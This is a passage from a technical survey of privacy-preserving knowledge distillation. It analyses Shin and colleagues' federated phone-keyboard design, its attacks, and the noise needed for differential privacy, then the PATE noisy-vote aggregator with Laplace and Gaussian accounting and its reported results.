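| Server's model before the procedure | 1.496 | 1.301 | 1.328 |
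| Average single phone (100 phones) | 1.269 | 1.359 | 1.346 |
| All 100 phones averaged | 1.242 | 1.333 | 1.321 |
| Server's model after, with 10 phones | 1.250 | 1.336 | 1.324 |
| Server's model after, with 50 phones | 1.248 | 1.334 | 1.323 |
| Server's model after, with 100 phones | 1.247 | 1.334 | 1.322 |

The server's model improved greatly on the private words, almost matching the phones' averaged predictions it learned from. It got slightly worse on everything else because it had adapted to the phones' text, so its performance on the whole test set barely changed.

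Ten phones worked almost as well as a hundred. This is not very surprising, since all the phones held text from the same newspaper and the same few words were new to all of them. Real phones would differ much more in topic and style. The test data also contained nothing private. The test shows that the server can learn words that many phones share, but it does not measure what happens to a name or address that only one phone has seen.

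### What the third party can work out

Shin and colleagues added no noise. The third party receives each phone's labels but not the text they belong to, and the server has the text but receives only averages of the labels. The researchers argue that an attacker would therefore have to break into both to violate an individual's privacy. In a footnote, they mention that the third party could mix random noise into the labels, but they treat this as outside the paper's scope.

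The argument about the third party depends on the text staying secret, but the server sends the text to every phone. A third party that enrols one phone of its own gets all the text and a copy of the server's starting model.

Even without a phone, a third party that has the model may be able to rebuild the text from the labels. Each label is a prediction from all the characters before it, so different texts generally produce different labels. Starting from the beginning, the third party tries each of the 30 symbols as the next character, computes the label that would follow, and keeps the symbol whose label matches the one it received. This takes about 30 times as much computation as labelling the text once, which is feasible.

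In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) carried out this kind of attack on Transformers, the type of network in most current language models. They matched the model's internal state at each position instead of its probabilities, and recovered the exact text. They also proved that two different texts have zero probability of leading to the same final state if the model's parameters start from ordinary random values. They found no such case in billions of comparisons on six models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from internal states to the probabilities for the next token, which the third party would see.

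These proofs don't cover Shin's phones exactly. They concern Transformers, though the reasoning probably carries over to the phones' recurrent networks, which also consist of smooth functions. They assume exact real numbers, while phones would send rounded ones. They also guarantee only that the labels differ. The difference could be tiny, which matters because the third party would be matching with the server's starting model, while each phone has trained its own copy further. But the third party has labels from up to a hundred phones for every position, and the right character has to fit all of them. The copies also hadn't moved very far from the original, judging by their scores of 1.359 and 1.301 on text without private words.

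An attacker can sometimes recover text without a copy of the model. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) was the first work to reconstruct text directly from a language model's probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to guess a hidden prompt from the probabilities that the target model returned over several steps. For one chat model, the network recovered 60 per cent of hidden programming prompts exactly, up from 17 per cent for the best earlier method, but only 13 per cent of a set of conversational prompts. The third party's task is easier in one way, because it sees a prediction after every character, while this network saw only the predictions that came after the hidden text. But the network was trained on the target model's answers to about two million known prompts,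 which a third party without any access to the phones' models could not collect.

Once it has the text, the third party can interpret each phone's labels in context. If only one phone gives a high probability to W after the word FREEMAN and a space, its owner has probably written or received something about Wigton.

### What the server can work out

Although the server sees only averages, the company that runs it can work out one phone's exact answer if it controls all the others. The company usually decides which phones take part, and it can run phones of its own. In the earlier example with five phones, suppose it controls phones 1 to 4. The average for cat is 0.59, so the five values add up to 2.95. The company's phones account for 2.50 of that, which leaves exactly 0.45 for phone 5. The same subtraction gives 0.50 for dog and 0.05 for fox.

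Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, used this attack on systems in which phones send updates to a shared model's parameters. Their server fills a training round with fake devices that contribute zeros, so the total is one real user's update, and a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the total doesn't protect it. They reconstructed images and text this way. Fake devices are practical for a large company, since Google researchers once inserted 189 of them into the training of Google's phone keyboard as an experiment. *STAR* (2021), a system for collecting reports that become readable only when enough people send the same one, treats such attacks by the server as unavoidable in any system of its kind.

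The server may be able to recover a phone's soft label without using fake phones. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer who sees only how many staff are receiving prenatal care, and notices that the number rose on the day a particular person was hired. Shin's server could similarly submit the same text before and after a phone joins. If there are 100 phones before and 101 after, it can multiply the new average by 101 and subtract 100 times the old average to get the new phone's soft label. This is exact as long as the other phones haven't retrained in between.

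The server also writes the questions, so it can submit FREEMAN, see which letter the isolated phone rates most likely to come next, add that letter and ask again. The server learned the word January in the same way, but here it can extract a phrase that only one person has typed. The averages can reveal such a phrase even when the server hasn't isolated the phone. If 99 phones give a letter almost no probability and one gives it a probability near 1, the average is about 0.01, and a server that receives the exact number can detect this. Researchers later measured how much student models leak when nobody adds noise to their labels.

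### Noise for ten million labels

Differential privacy would close this gap, because it protects each phone's data even from an attacker who already knows every other phone's data. The third party would add central noise to each average, so people would have to trust it fully. The amount of noise needed depends on how many averages the server receives. Ten million is low for this method, a fifth of the 50 million in Shin's example.

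Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, provide convenient rules for the calculation. They describe the privacy loss with one number, $\rho$. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on a result with $L_2$ sensitivity $\Delta_2$, the loss is

$$\rho=\frac{\Delta_2^2}{2\sigma^2} .$$

The losses of separate releases add up. One phone can move an average of $M$ soft labels by at most $\sqrt2/M$, so $k$ averages have a total loss of

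$$\rho=k\cdot\frac{2/M^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{k}{M^2\sigma^2} .$$

This converts to ordinary differential privacy through

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

Take a total $\rho$ of 0.05 and a delta of 0.000001. Epsilon is then $0.05+2\sqrt{0.05\times13.8}$, or about 1.7. (The conversion is slightly pessimistic, and an exact calculation gives about 1.4.) Solving for the noise gives

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{k}{\rho}}=\frac{\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000/0.05}}{M}\approx\frac{14{,}000}{M} .$$

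The probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but the standard deviation is about 14 with 1,000 phones and about 0.014 with a million. With the hundred phones of Shin's largest test, it would be about 140.

The server's later text depends on the averages it has already received, so the rule for adding up privacy losses must hold when each query depends on earlier answers. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) gives such a rule.

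Laplace noise does far worse under the simple rule that adds up epsilons. The absolute changes in each average can sum to $2/M$, so with $M = 1{,}000$ phones, the changes across ten million averages can sum to 20,000. Dividing by an epsilon of 1.7 gives a noise scale of nearly 12,000. Steinke shows that the simple rule cannot be improved if delta must be exactly zero, because some outputs reach the full privacy loss. In his example, these outputs occur only when every draw of the noise is positive, which has probability $2^{-k}$ for $k$ releases and is too unlikely to matter for ten million.

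Allowing Laplace noise the same delta as Gaussian noise removes most of the gap between them. By Bun and Steinke's rule, a release with privacy loss $\varepsilon$ has a $\rho$ of at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. For 1,000 phones and a total $\rho$ of 0.05, this bound lowers the Laplace scale from about 12,000 to 20. Under the simple rule, the same noise would have an epsilon of 1,000. A scale of 20 means a standard deviation of about 28, twice the Gaussian figure, so the composition rule matters far more here than the type of noise.

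With 1,000 phones, either kind of noise makes a label unusable. The student can average out some noise over similar contexts, such as the many places where the text reads JANUAR, but reducing the noise from 14 to 0.14 takes 10,000 labels for the same context. At that rate, ten million labels cover only 1,000 contexts.

The equation for $\sigma$ implies that the number of phones must grow in proportion to $\sqrt k$ to keep the noise and privacy the same when releasing $k$ averages. Bun and Steinke give the same growth rate for simple averages in general under Gaussian noise. Under Laplace noise with a delta of zero, they show that the number of participants must grow in proportion to $k$. The table shows how many phones would keep the standard deviation at 0.014 with an epsilon of about 1.7.

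| Averaged labels released | Phones needed, Gaussian noise | Phones needed, Laplace noise with delta at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | about 120,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | about 12 million |
| 10 million | 1 million | about 1.2 billion |
| 1 billion | 10 million | about 120 billion |

A million phones is a realistic number for a popular keyboard, but each phone would have to label all ten million characters. Even then, the noise would partly hide rare words. A word that one phone in a hundred uses adds at most 0.01 to the average for any letter, which is less than the noise on a single label, so the student would need many examples to learn it. The student would easily learn a word that most phones share.

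Accuracy in Shin's experiment hardly depended on the number of phones, so a company testing the method without noise could conclude that ten are enough. With noise, it needs either a very large number of phones or far fewer labels. The revised paper cites *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (October 2016), which uses fewer labels by having the teachers label only part of the student's public data. The student learns from the rest without labels.

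## 2016 to 2017: Laplace noise on the teachers' votes

Shin's design needed at least ten million labels, too many to protect with noise unless about a million phones take part. In October 2016, Nicolas Papernot and four co-authors posted *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, which describes a design that needs between 100 and 1,000 labels. They named the design Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, or PATE. The paper won a best paper award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2017.

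PATE's aggregator adds noise to the teachers' votes, whereas Hamm's added it to the student's weights. The student can therefore be any kind of model, including a deep neural network, but each label now uses up some of the privacy budget, and the student gets only the winning class for each input.

### How the vote works

The owner of a sensitive dataset splits it into $n$ parts with no record in common and trains one teacher on each part. Each teacher can use any learning method. For a public input $x$, every teacher names one class. The aggregator counts the votes $n_j(x)$ for each class $j$, adds separate Laplace noise to each count, and announces the class with the highest noisy count:

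$$f(x)=\arg\max_j\left\{n_j(x)+\mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\tfrac1\gamma\right)\right\}.$$

The noise has scale $1/\gamma$. The main experiments used 250 teachers and $\gamma = 0.05$, so the scale was 20 and the standard deviation about 28 votes. Suppose that 160 teachers read a handwritten digit as a 7 and the other 90 split evenly among the other nine digits. The noise may move each count by a few dozen, but 7 almost always still has the highest count. The aggregator releases only the label 7 and keeps the counts private.

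A large $\gamma$ means little noise and therefore weak privacy, but one sentence of the paper mistakenly states that "a large γ leads to a strong privacy guarantee". The relationship is correct later in the same paper, where a smaller $\gamma$ gives a smaller privacy cost, and in *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2020).

Papernot and Goodfellow, in *Privacy and machine learning*, explain the purpose of the noise with the example of a patient, Jane Smith, whose record went to one of four teachers. Because of her record, that teacher predicts cancer for patients who resemble her, and the vote on such a patient becomes two against two. With noise, "cancer" and "healthy" are equally likely to win, so the announced result reveals little about her teacher's vote. If nearly all the teachers agree, her record can hardly affect the result.

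In PATE, the aggregator answers a fixed number of queries, a student learns from the answers, and the owner releases the student and can discard the teachers. Like Hamm and colleagues, the PATE team chose not to publish the teachers or answer customers with noisy votes.

### The cost of one answer

If one teacher switches its vote from class $a$ to class $b$, the count for $a$ falls by one, the count for $b$ rises by one, and the others stay the same. The $L_1$ sensitivity of the counts is therefore 2. Dividing it by the noise scale, $1/\gamma$, gives each answer an epsilon of $2\gamma$ and a delta of zero, regardless of the number of classes.

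At $\gamma=0.05$ this is 0.1 per query. The paper's experimental section gives 0.05, which doesn't match its theorem. The code that Papernot and Goodfellow published with their explainer calculates it as two divided by the noise scale, which gives 0.1.

For $T$ queries, simply adding the epsilons gives $2\gamma T$, or 10 for 100 queries. The stronger composition theorem allows a small delta in exchange for a lower total:

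$$\varepsilon = 4T\gamma^2+2\gamma\sqrt{2T\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

With 100 queries, $\gamma=0.05$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the first term is $4\times100\times0.0025=1$. The square root is $\sqrt{200\times11.51}\approx48$, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 4.80. The total is 5.80, which matches the paper. With 1,000 queries and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the formula gives more than 26.

Those guarantees are weak. At an epsilon of 5.80, an attacker who accepts a 5 per cent false alarm rate could in principle identify more than 99 per cent of the records that were in the training data.

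### Charging less when the teachers agree

The formula assumes that each round of voting reveals as much private information as it could. In the example with 160 votes for 7, one teacher switching their vote barely changes the outcome. The data-dependent analysis uses the actual votes to calculate the size of this change, and counts less privacy loss when the change is small.

The calculation starts with the probability that the noise puts the wrong class on top. If the winner leads a rival by $g$ votes, the probability that the rival overtakes it is

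$$\frac{2+\gamma g}{4e^{\gamma g}} .$$

In the example, the winner leads each rival by 150 votes, so $\gamma g=0.05\times150=7.5$. The numerator is 9.5 and the denominator is $4e^{7.5}\approx7{,}232$, which gives about 0.13 per cent. Lemma 4 of the paper adds these probabilities over all the rivals, so with nine rivals the probability $q$ that anything other than 7 wins is at most 1.2 per cent.

If one teacher switches its vote, the $2\gamma$ guarantee means that the probability of a different winner can rise by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, from 1.18 to 1.31 per cent. The probability of a 7 falls from 98.82 to no lower than 98.69 per cent. An observer who sees "7" learns almost nothing about the switch, because these two probabilities differ by about one part in 800. The ratio can reach $e^{0.1}$, or 1.105, only in the rare case of a different winner.

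To add up such small losses, the team used the moments accountant, a tool from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). For each query it computes $\alpha(l)$, the logarithm of the average of $e^{lC}$, where $C$ is the privacy loss of the announced answer and $l$ is a positive number. The $\alpha$ values of separate queries add up, and the total converts to

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sum\alpha(l)+\ln(1/\delta)}{l}$$

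for whichever $l$ gives the lowest result. Theorem 3 of the PATE paper bounds the cost of a query by

$$\alpha(l)\le\log\left[(1-q)\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e^{2\gamma}q}\right)^{l}+q\,e^{2\gamma l}\right].$$

The two terms inside the brackets correspond to the expected winner and to any other winner. At $l=8$, the bound for the example is 0.024. The bound that doesn't depend on the votes, $2\gamma^2l(l+1)$, is 0.36, fifteen times as large. A hundred queries like this one would have a total epsilon of $(2.4+11.5)/8$, or about 1.74, instead of 5.80.

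The saving depends on the teachers agreeing. If the two leading classes are nearly tied, Theorem 3 no longer helps and the query adds the full 0.36 to the total, as much as fifteen queries with a lead of 150. In 2018, Papernot and his co-authors switched to Gaussian noise and left such queries unanswered.

The PATE team argued that agreement among the teachers lowers the privacy loss, and computed the loss for particular votes. Saeidian and colleagues proved that this holds for every noise distribution with a log-concave density, including Laplace and Gaussian noise. They measured privacy differently, by how much an answer can help someone who knows every record but one to guess the missing record. With four classes and $\gamma=0.1$, this leakage is never more than 0.086 per query. When 100 other teachers vote 90, 5, 5 and 0, it is at most 0.001. When only 10 other teachers vote, and they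 split 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 0.085.

Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, reran the noisy vote on 10,000 of the original vote counts for each of the two image datasets. At equal privacy, Laplace and Gaussian noise produced almost equally accurate labels. The comparison used worst-case privacy accounting, so it does not cover any advantage Gaussian noise may have under data-dependent accounting.

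### What the student loses without soft labels

A hard label does not show how close the vote was. If 126 teachers vote for cat and 124 for dog, the overtaking formula gives dog a 47 per cent chance of winning. The student still receives a single definite label, although the choice was close to a coin toss. A soft label, here the share of votes each class received, would show that the photograph is ambiguous.

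The PATE team tested soft labels with 50 teachers on photographs of house numbers. They summed the teachers' probabilities, trained students on the result at temperatures of 1 and 5, and compared them with a student trained on the winning class. The students trained on soft labels were more accurate, but the team judged the improvement too small to justify the extra privacy loss from revealing all the probabilities. They added no noise in this test, so it doesn't show how soft labels would have compared with noise added.

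Under worst-case accounting, publishing all ten noisy counts causes no extra privacy loss, because the $2\gamma$ guarantee already covers them. The composition formula overstates the loss even when all ten are published, because it allows for any procedure with an epsilon of 0.1 per query and doesn't use the exact shape of Laplace noise. Calculating directly from the Laplace distribution gives an epsilon of about 3.6 for 100 queries, with every noisy count published.

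*Free Gap Information from the Differentially Private Sparse Vector and Noisy Max* (2019) proves that the aggregator in a noisy vote can release both the winner and its noisy gap to the runner-up with the same privacy loss as releasing the winner alone.

The privacy gain from hard labels comes entirely from the data-dependent analysis. When the winner leads by 150 votes, one teacher switching its vote is very unlikely to change the winner, but it still changes two of the counts by one vote each. At $l=8$, publishing the noisy counts adds about 0.17 to the privacy loss per query, however strongly the teachers agree, while publishing only the winner adds 0.024 in the example.

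The noise would also blur the soft labels. With 250 teachers, Laplace noise of scale 20 gives each vote share a standard deviation of about 0.11. That would hide the 4 per cent of votes that each losing digit received in the example, and small probabilities like these made soft labels so informative in Hinton's experiments. The loss is more serious where the teachers are divided.

Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, tested noisy soft labels on data about bank customers and Parkinson's patients. They added Gaussian noise to the vote counts, used the noisy counts as weights in the student's training, and counted the worst-case privacy loss for both soft and hard labels. Students trained on soft labels were at least as accurate as those trained on hard labels, and the noise harmed majority and minority groups more equally. The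 advantage of hard labels in PATE depends on strong agreement among the teachers and on whether a data-dependent epsilon can count as a guarantee.

### An epsilon that reveals the data

The data-dependent epsilon is calculated from the votes, which depend on private records. An attacker who knows how 249 teachers voted on a query could calculate the epsilon for each possible vote by the last teacher and see which matches the published figure. The PATE paper therefore states that the final epsilon should not be revealed.

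Its remedy, based on Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith's work on smooth sensitivity, is to add noise to the epsilon, which is itself computed from private data. One teacher changing its vote can sometimes change the epsilon a lot, so noise scaled to the worst case would be far too large. Smooth sensitivity instead scales the noise to a bound that reflects the actual votes and changes only gradually between neighbouring datasets. The team put the required noise at less than 0.5 for their digit experiments and less than 1.0 for the house numbers, but they reported epsilons without it. Papernot, Song and colleagues later estimated in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) that protecting the epsilon increases it by less than 50 per cent.

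*Generalized PTR* (2023) finds two problems with this remedy. The amount of noise also depends on private data, so the aggregator cannot publish how much it added, and readers cannot judge how far off the published epsilon might be. The noise is also equally likely to raise or lower epsilon, so about half the time the published value is below the real one. A buyer might then see an epsilon of, say, 1.7 for a student whose labels had a real epsilon of 2.04, and the guarantee would be false.

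The paper proposes a test in place of the published estimate. The aggregator fixes a privacy budget before it looks at the votes. It then computes a noisy upper bound on the data-dependent privacy loss, with enough margin that the bound almost certainly exceeds the real loss. If the bound is within the budget, the aggregator releases the student, and otherwise it releases nothing. The published epsilon is the budget plus the privacy loss from the test, and neither depends on the votes.

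*Generalized PTR* tried this with 400 teachers and 200 queries on handwritten digits. On inputs where the teachers agreed strongly, the test gave an epsilon between the unprotected data-dependent value and the worst-case value. On inputs chosen because the teachers disagreed, its advantage over the worst-case analysis shrank, and when the noise was large, the worst-case analysis did better.

The original PATE epsilons therefore describe the privacy loss from the labels for one particular set of votes, so they are not standard differential privacy guarantees, which must hold for every possible dataset. For the digit student with 100 labels, the paper reports an epsilon of 2.04, while a bound that holds for any votes is about 3.6. An attacker who accepts 5 per cent false alarms could identify at most 38 per cent of the training records at an epsilon of 2.04, and at most 97 per cent at 3.6.

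### A student that needs few labels

Keeping the number of queries low matters under either kind of accounting, so the team tried several ways to use fewer labels. They trained a pair of networks to recognise whether two images show the same thing, so that the student could copy labels from similar images, but the matches were too unreliable. They also trained a separate model for each class and sent the teachers only the inputs on which these models were inconclusive, which improved accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. In the simplest method, they trained a student on some labels, let it classify the remaining inputs, and had the teachers label those where it was least confident. This added 4 to 10 points for the same number of queries.

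That method has a drawback under data-dependent accounting, because images that confuse the student probably often divide the teachers too, and a divided vote adds the most to the privacy loss.

The best results came from semi-supervised learning, in which the student trains on a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. The team used a generative adversarial network, which trains two models against each other. One generates fake images, and the other, in this case the student, learns to tell them from real ones. For digits, the student has eleven possible answers, one for each digit and one for "fake". It is trained to choose the right digit for labelled images, any of the ten digits for unlabelled images, and "fake" for generated images. It learns from the unlabelled images what digits look like in general, and the labels mainly teach it which group of images has which name.

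This allowed the student to become more accurate than the labels it learned from. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the average teacher was right 83.86 per cent of the time and the noisy vote 93.18 per cent, but the student reached 98 per cent. The advantage may not carry over to data such as medical records, where the classes are less visibly distinct than digits.

### Digits, house numbers and hospital patients

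The team used 250 teachers and noise of scale 20 in all the experiments below. SVHN is a set of house numbers photographed from the street. Adult contains the census records that Pathak and colleagues had divided among five parties. The diabetes task is to predict whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days. Delta was one in a million for SVHN and one in 100,000 for the rest. The third column shows the epsilon from the composition formula, which does not depend on the votes.

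| Data | Labels | Epsilon from the formula | Data-dependent epsilon | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 5.8 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 25.2 | 8.03 | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| SVHN | 500 | 16.8 | 5.04 | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 26.6 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |
| Adult | 500 | 15.7 | 2.66 | 83% | 85% |
| Diabetes | 500 | 15.7 | 1.44 | 93.94% | 93.81% |

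Another 900 labels quadrupled the MNIST student's epsilon and barely improved its accuracy. House numbers are harder to classify, and the second 500 labels raised accuracy on them by eight points. The resulting epsilon of 8.19 is a very weak guarantee, even if one accepts the data-dependent figure.

The diabetes result is partly an effect of the accounting. The team tried values of $l$ only up to 8, and at $l = 8$ the delta term alone contributes $11.51/8 = 1.44$. The 500 labels therefore added almost nothing to the privacy loss, which could happen only if the teachers were nearly unanimous about almost every patient. Each teacher had learned from about 136 patients, so the task was probably much easier than it sounds.

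The main alternative to PATE on MNIST was the method in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, which trains one model directly on the private data and adds noise to every update of the model's weights. It uses no teachers and no public data. It reached 97 per cent accuracy at an epsilon of 8. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) also lists its accuracy at smaller epsilons, 95 per cent at 2 and 90 per cent at 0.5. PATE did better than this even at its worst-case epsilon of 3.6.

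Still, the comparison was not quite even, because the rival started from a weaker network and the PATE student also had 9,000 unlabelled images from the MNIST test set, which come from the same source as the private ones. The team measured accuracy on the remaining 1,000 test images, so 98 per cent means about 20 errors, and chance alone could move that figure by nearly a point either way. Such differences are a common problem in this field. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) proposes a test of whether an improvement is statistically significant, because private training adds randomness.

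Shokri and Shmatikov had reported about 92 per cent accuracy on SVHN in 2015, slightly better than PATE. But their epsilon was above 2 for each of 300,000 parameters, which adds up to more than 600,000, too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

Later versions of noisy training overtook PATE on MNIST. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* also lists versions that reached 98.1 per cent at an epsilon of 2.93 and 98.52 per cent at 1.71.

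### How many teachers

A larger ensemble of teachers can tolerate more noise. On both image datasets, the winning label's average lead over the runner-up stayed above 60 per cent of the teachers as the ensemble grew. The table shows the effect of noise of scale 20 when the lead is exactly 60 per cent.

| Teachers | Lead in votes | Chance that one rival overtakes the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 43% |
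| 100 | 60 | 6% |
| 250 | 150 | 0.1% |

The noise makes the label close to random with ten teachers but rarely changes it with 250, and the data-dependent privacy loss falls as well. But adding teachers leaves each one with less training data. At 250 teachers, each one had 240 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, about 24 per digit, which is why the average teacher was right only 84 per cent of the time. Beyond some point, the teachers become so inaccurate that they stop agreeing, and the winning label's lead shrinks again. Tran and colleagues observed that very large ensembles can lower the student's accuracy even without noise.

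The best number of teachers depends on the task. SVHN is harder than MNIST but has far more images, and its teachers were almost as accurate. The PATE team expected tasks with many classes to need more teachers, but they tested at most ten classes. In *Private-kNN*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) objected that labelled images are often expensive, so splitting them into many parts wastes them. They proposed a nearest-neighbour method that avoids the split.

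An organisation with a central dataset can choose how many teachers to divide it among, but data on phones is already divided by owner. The company can recruit thousands of phones as teachers without reducing the data each one trains on, but it cannot give a phone more data than its owner has produced, or a more balanced selection. PATE's privacy proof holds for any division of the data. Its accuracy and data-dependent epsilon, however, rely on agreement among the teachers, and phones whose owners photograph different things will agree less than teachers trained on parts of a central dataset.

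### One record or one phone

The PATE paper defines its guarantee for datasets that differ in one training example. Its proof also covers any change to one teacher's data, because it allows for one example changing its teacher's vote on every query. The same epsilon therefore applies to all the data on a phone if each phone's model is one teacher.

Data shared between phones weakens this protection considerably. A person whose photographs are on four phones can change four votes, which raises the privacy loss per query from 0.1 to 0.4. The composition formula then gives a total privacy loss of about 35 for 100 queries, instead of 5.80.

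As in Hamm's and Shin's designs, people have to trust the aggregator, which sees every vote without noise. It can't delete the exact counts straight after the vote, because the data-dependent analysis needs them. Papernot and Goodfellow's published code writes these counts to a file for the accounting script to read later. Anyone who obtains that file and knows how all but one of the teachers voted can work out the remaining teacher's vote on every query by subtraction. Researchers later found ways to recover such counts from the noisy answers alone.

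## 2018: Gaussian noise and unanswered queries

PATE's first aggregator answered every query, even the near-ties that add the most to the privacy loss and often produce a wrong label. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot and colleagues changed the aggregator to add Gaussian noise to the votes instead of Laplace noise, and to leave a query unanswered if too few teachers agree. They also tested PATE on a harder task, with 150 classes and many wrong labels in the private data.

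### The Gaussian vote

The aggregator still announces the class with the highest noisy count, but the noise on each count $n_j(x)$ is now Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$f(x)=\arg\max_j\left\{n_j(x)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\right\}.$$

The team measured the privacy loss with Renyi differential privacy. Let $P$ be the distribution of the announced answer on the real data, and $Q$ its distribution after one teacher's data changes. The Renyi divergence of order $\lambda$ between them is

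$$D_\lambda(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\ln\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\lambda-1}\right].$$

A higher order gives more weight to rare answers that are much more likely under one dataset than the other. The divergence of order $\lambda = l+1$ equals $\alpha(l)/l$, where $\alpha(l)$ is the quantity used in the Laplace analysis.

For Gaussian noise, the divergence is at most $\lambda\rho$, where $\rho=\Delta_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$ is Bun and Steinke's measure of privacy loss. One switched vote changes two counts by one each, so $\Delta_2^2=2$ and the divergence is at most $\lambda/\sigma^2$. This bound covers all the noisy counts together, so the same formula applies to the soft labels of Tran and colleagues.

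Like the $\alpha$ values, the divergences of separate queries add up at any fixed order, and the total converts to ordinary differential privacy through

$$\varepsilon=\sum D_\lambda+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda-1}.$$

With $\sigma=40$, each answer adds $14/1600$ at order 14, so the first term for 100 answers is 0.875. With a delta of 0.00001, the second term is $11.51/13$, or 0.886, and epsilon is the sum of the two, 1.76. The first term grows with the order while the second shrinks, so the aggregator searches for the order with the smallest sum.

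This route always needs a delta above zero. However, vote counts have a limited range, and *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise* (2024) proves that choosing the highest of several bounded values after adding Gaussian noise satisfies differential privacy with delta at zero. The epsilon depends on the sensitivity and on the range of the values relative to the noise.

### How often each noise changes the winner

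If the winner leads a rival by $g$ votes, Gaussian noise lets the rival overtake it with probability $\frac12\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{g}{2\sigma}\right)$, where erfc is the complementary error function, which measures the tail of a normal distribution. The Laplace figures below come from the corresponding formula in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*.

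A fair comparison sets the Gaussian standard deviation equal to the Laplace scale, because the worst-case epsilon over many queries is then about the same for both. At a scale of 20, for example, the epsilon for 100 queries is about 3.6 with either noise.

| Winner's lead, in noise scales | Rival overtakes, Gaussian | Rival overtakes, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 7 |
| 4 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 36 |
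| 6 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 8 | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 1,200 |

When one label leads another by four noise scales, the noise reverses their order with probability 0.0023 if it is Gaussian and 0.027 if it is Laplace, a ratio of about 12. Papernot and colleagues illustrated the same case with $e^{-16}$ against $e^{-4}$, a ratio of about 160,000, but their illustration drops the constants. The difference between two Gaussian draws has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the Gaussian exponent at this lead is $-4$ rather than $-16$, which matches a bound in their appendix.

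The thinner Gaussian tail matters more when there are many classes, because each rival has its own chance of overtaking the winner through noise. Suppose the winner leads every rival by eight noise scales. Under Laplace noise, the bound on the chance of a wrong winner is 0.75 per cent with ten classes and 12.5 per cent with 150. The Gaussian bound with 150 classes is about one in a million.

### What agreement saves

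The data-dependent analysis had to be redone for Gaussian noise. One Laplace vote can never have a privacy loss above $2\gamma$, and the earlier proof used that limit for the unlikely answers. Gaussian noise has no such limit in the standard analysis. Papernot and colleagues instead used the Renyi guarantee at two higher orders, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, to control the unlikely answers at order $\lambda$. If $q$ bounds the probability that anything but the expected winner comes out, the divergence is at most

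$$\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\ln\left[(1-q)\left(\frac{1-q}{1-(qe^{\varepsilon_2})^{(\mu_2-1)/\mu_2}}\right)^{\lambda-1}+q\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon_1}}{q^{1/(\mu_1-1)}}\right)^{\lambda-1}\right],$$

with $\varepsilon_i=\mu_i/\sigma^2$. The best choice is $\mu_2=\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/q)}$ and $\mu_1=\mu_2+1$. The aggregator uses this bound or $\lambda/\sigma^2$, whichever is smaller.

In the earlier example, 160 of 250 teachers voted for 7 and ten voted for each other digit. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 20, $q$ is about one in two million, compared with 1.2 per cent for Laplace noise of scale 20. At order 9, the divergence is about 0.0000015 for the Gaussian and 0.003 for Laplace. A hundred such answers have an epsilon of about 0.48 with Gaussian noise and 1.05 with Laplace when the order is unrestricted in both analyses. The earlier Laplace figure of 1.74 came from stopping at $l=8$. Most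 of the Gaussian epsilon comes from the delta term.

Adding more noise can raise this data-dependent epsilon. At a standard deviation of 40, the chance of a different winner rises to 3.6 per cent, and the same hundred answers have an epsilon of about 1.7, close to the worst-case 1.76. *Generalized PTR* describes a similar pattern for votes on handwritten digits, where the data-dependent epsilon hardly changed as the noise grew.

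Papernot and colleagues compared Laplace and Gaussian noise on the 150-class task with 1,000 teachers and 4,000 queries, and Gaussian noise gave the lower epsilon at every level of label accuracy. Rinberg and colleagues used ten classes and worst-case accounting. They tested noise with densities proportional to $e^{-|x|^\beta/\sigma}$, with $\beta$ from 1 (Laplace) through 2 (Gaussian) to 4, and found that the shape barely affected the labels. The advantage of Gaussian noise in PATE therefore seems to come mainly from the data-dependent analysis and from tasks with many classes.

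### Leaving queries unanswered

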